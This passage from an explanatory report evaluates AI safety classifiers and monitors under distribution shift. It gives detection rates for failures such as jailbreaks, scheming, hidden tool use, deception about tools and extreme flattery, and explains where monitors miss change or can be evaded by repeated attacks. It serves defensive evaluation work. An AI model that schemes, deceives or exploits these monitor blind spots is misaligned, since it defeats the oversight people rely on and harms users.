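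They also added two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. One measures how surprising a conversation's words are to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the guard model's activations lie from those for safe training conversations. A weighted sum combines these scores with the guard model's own. The researchers chose the weight without using any of the seven test sets, so the new failures remained unseen. For a guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the monitors caught these shares of unsafe conversations:

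| Test set | Guard model | With activation detector | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
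| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar conversations. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the guard model caught 31.3% on average, and both detectors together raised this to 39.2%. If a developer had published only the 90.8% figure, users could not have learned from it that the same monitor missed every example of insecure code.

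The detectors help, but not where the guard model is weakest. They also helped less at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.5%, where the best combination improved the eight-set average by only 2.3 percentage points. However, with both detectors, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a model about 20 times larger achieved without them (36.0%).

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the activation detector raised the share flagged to 98.4%. Including just 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% and left the average detection rate at 44.8%. A company that adds such a detector should expect a burst of false alarms whenever it enters a new market.

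Another option is to train on more kinds of failure. The researchers trained guard models on six of the unfamiliar sets and tested them on the seventh. The variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but for most failures it helped little more than training on the most similar set alone.

### Looking for change without labels

A company usually learns about new failures late, because live traffic arrives without labels. It can still monitor the distribution of scores, p(f), which doesn't require labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the most recent scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. In tests on four classifiers, this detected 86.8% of changes, on average about 40 cases after they began. But these changes were drastic, from benign traffic to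 mostly harmful traffic. On mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the alarm was recalibrated for it.

When harm is rare, a classifier could stop catching it altogether without a noticeable change in the score distribution, p(f). At a base rate of one in 10,000, the three-score classifier gives a score of 0.9 to about 4,100 of every million exchanges, and 60 of these are harmful. If every harmful exchange began to score 0.01, the number scoring 0.9 would fall to about 4,040, but chance alone typically changes that number by about 64.

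### Separate error estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead estimate how often the classifier's verdicts are wrong. Because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, they train a separate linear probe for each verdict. Each probe uses the classifier's activations to estimate the probability that the verdict agrees with the company's written policy. If that probability is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

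Sandoval and Topcu show why a single accuracy estimate for both verdicts can mislead. Suppose that among cases with the same score, 90% received a "safe" verdict, which was right 95% of the time, and the other 10% received an "unsafe" verdict, which was right 60% of the time. The pooled estimate would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, which is only 3.5 percentage points too low for the "safe" verdicts but 31.5 points too high for the "unsafe" ones.

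They tested the idea on three classifiers and two datasets, with ten random splits of the data for each combination. In all 60 paired comparisons, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than one pooled probe did. The average gains for the six combinations ranged from 0.84 to 5.26 percentage points. Almost all the gain came from letting the two probes use different features. The argument about pooled estimates would be a reason to calibrate the verdicts separately too, but doing so changed the averages by less than 0.03 points.

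The full method had higher agreement than the original classifiers in all six combinations and caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content they had missed. Agreement rose most for a classifier called Beaver, from 78.7% to 92.0% on one dataset. False alarms rose in three combinations and fell in the other three.

"Agreement with the policy" here means agreement with a language model that applied the policy, and the probes learned from that model's labels. When Sandoval and Topcu used human labels instead, agreement rose in four combinations but fell in two. For WildGuard, it fell from 98.7% to 95.7% on one dataset.

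#### Ten simulated campaigns

The same estimates can reveal change without new labels. As long as they remain calibrated, the average estimated chance of harm among "safe" verdicts estimates the share of those verdicts that miss harm. For each type of verdict, the monitor counts the cases where the estimated chance of a correct verdict is below 50% and those where it is below 95%. It raises an alarm if either count stays above its usual rate.

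To test this, the researchers left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and then added them, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. In each campaign, the new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 cases. The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, ten per category, and the new category's median share at the first alarm was 11.5%. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign.

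A share of 11.5% is high for a serious harm. On this schedule, about 420 cases from the campaign would have arrived before the alarm. These runs don't show whether the monitor would detect a campaign that stayed at one case in 10,000. A simpler test that compared score distributions also detected the campaign in all 100 runs, at a median share of 13.4% and with no false alarms, so the new method's advantage in detection is small.

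The monitor's main weakness is that it can't detect changes that don't affect its event rates. If the classifier misses a new kind of harm and the probe gives a high probability that the "safe" verdict is correct, the monitor doesn't count an event. This may have happened when the researchers ran several campaigns in succession and treated each one as normal traffic after dealing with it. Two later campaigns, one involving fraud and one involving material harm, raised no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any cases, so there were no labels to show whether these campaigns were harmless.

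To repair the system after an alarm, the company labels up to 1,200 recent cases in batches of 300, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the repair if the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the change. Repairs succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, usually with 600 labels in total. But the retrained probes had a higher detection rate than the old probes on the same cases in only 44 of those 79. In the other 35, the main benefit of the labels was evidence that the system still met its standard.

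Sandoval and Topcu simulated all of this drift with recorded data, and their method does not assume an adversary. Real attackers would not have to follow a steady schedule or stay within one category of harm.

### The objection from determined adversaries

Security researchers can object that a joint distribution is the wrong thing to study. It weights each kind of request by how common it was in the test, but an attacker can keep trying until something works and then use it again. If a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker then repeats what worked, the detection rate for their requests could fall close to zero. Leong found that attackers who know how a classifier and its monitor work can sometimes evade both.

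This is a good reason not to present an average detection rate as protection against skilled attackers. The same applies to the AUROC and the true-positive rate at a fixed threshold, which are calculated from the same test cases. A better measure is how much effort skilled testers need to find a weakness. Cunningham et al. measured this by counting weaknesses per thousand attempts.

But average-case statistics still apply to false alarms. Most users of a chatbot aren't attacking it, and a clever attack doesn't change the scores of other users' harmless requests. A company needs p(f|x) for benign traffic to know how many of these users it will block and how many flags its reviewers must read.

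The averages also describe ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files or a user who copies a well-known jailbreak. In Piet and colleagues' data, such jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up. A detector with a 99% detection rate will catch about 99% of these cases, as long as the test cases resemble current ones. A company worried about both kinds of failure needs the joint distribution for ordinary traffic and the results of a recent attack test.

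### Evidence that a published evaluation still holds

The easiest check is whether the company still uses the same classifier, threshold, monitored model and definition of harm. If the definition has changed, so has p(x|f). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a change in the relation between cases and labels as the hardest type of dataset shift, because correcting for it requires information such as new labelled examples.

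If all four are the same, the company can look for the following evidence:

- The distribution of scores in current traffic matches the published one after adjustment for the base rate, both overall and within each language and type of request.
- Reviewers who label a random sample of current traffic, without seeing the scores, find the same false-positive rate.
- The classifier catches the same share of harmful cases that first appeared after its training ended, with a separate result for each kind of harm.
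- Where interventions affect the outcome, random exceptions or comparisons near the threshold support the published precision.
- Skilled testers with up-to-date knowledge need at least as much effort as before to find a weakness.

The third item is the hardest to obtain and the most informative about misses. If the old and new tests each contain 200 harmful cases, a true-positive rate of 60% has to fall by about ten percentage points before the difference is clearly more than chance. Rerunning the original cases after a model update would detect a smaller fall, because each case is compared with itself, but it would not cover attacks invented after the first test.
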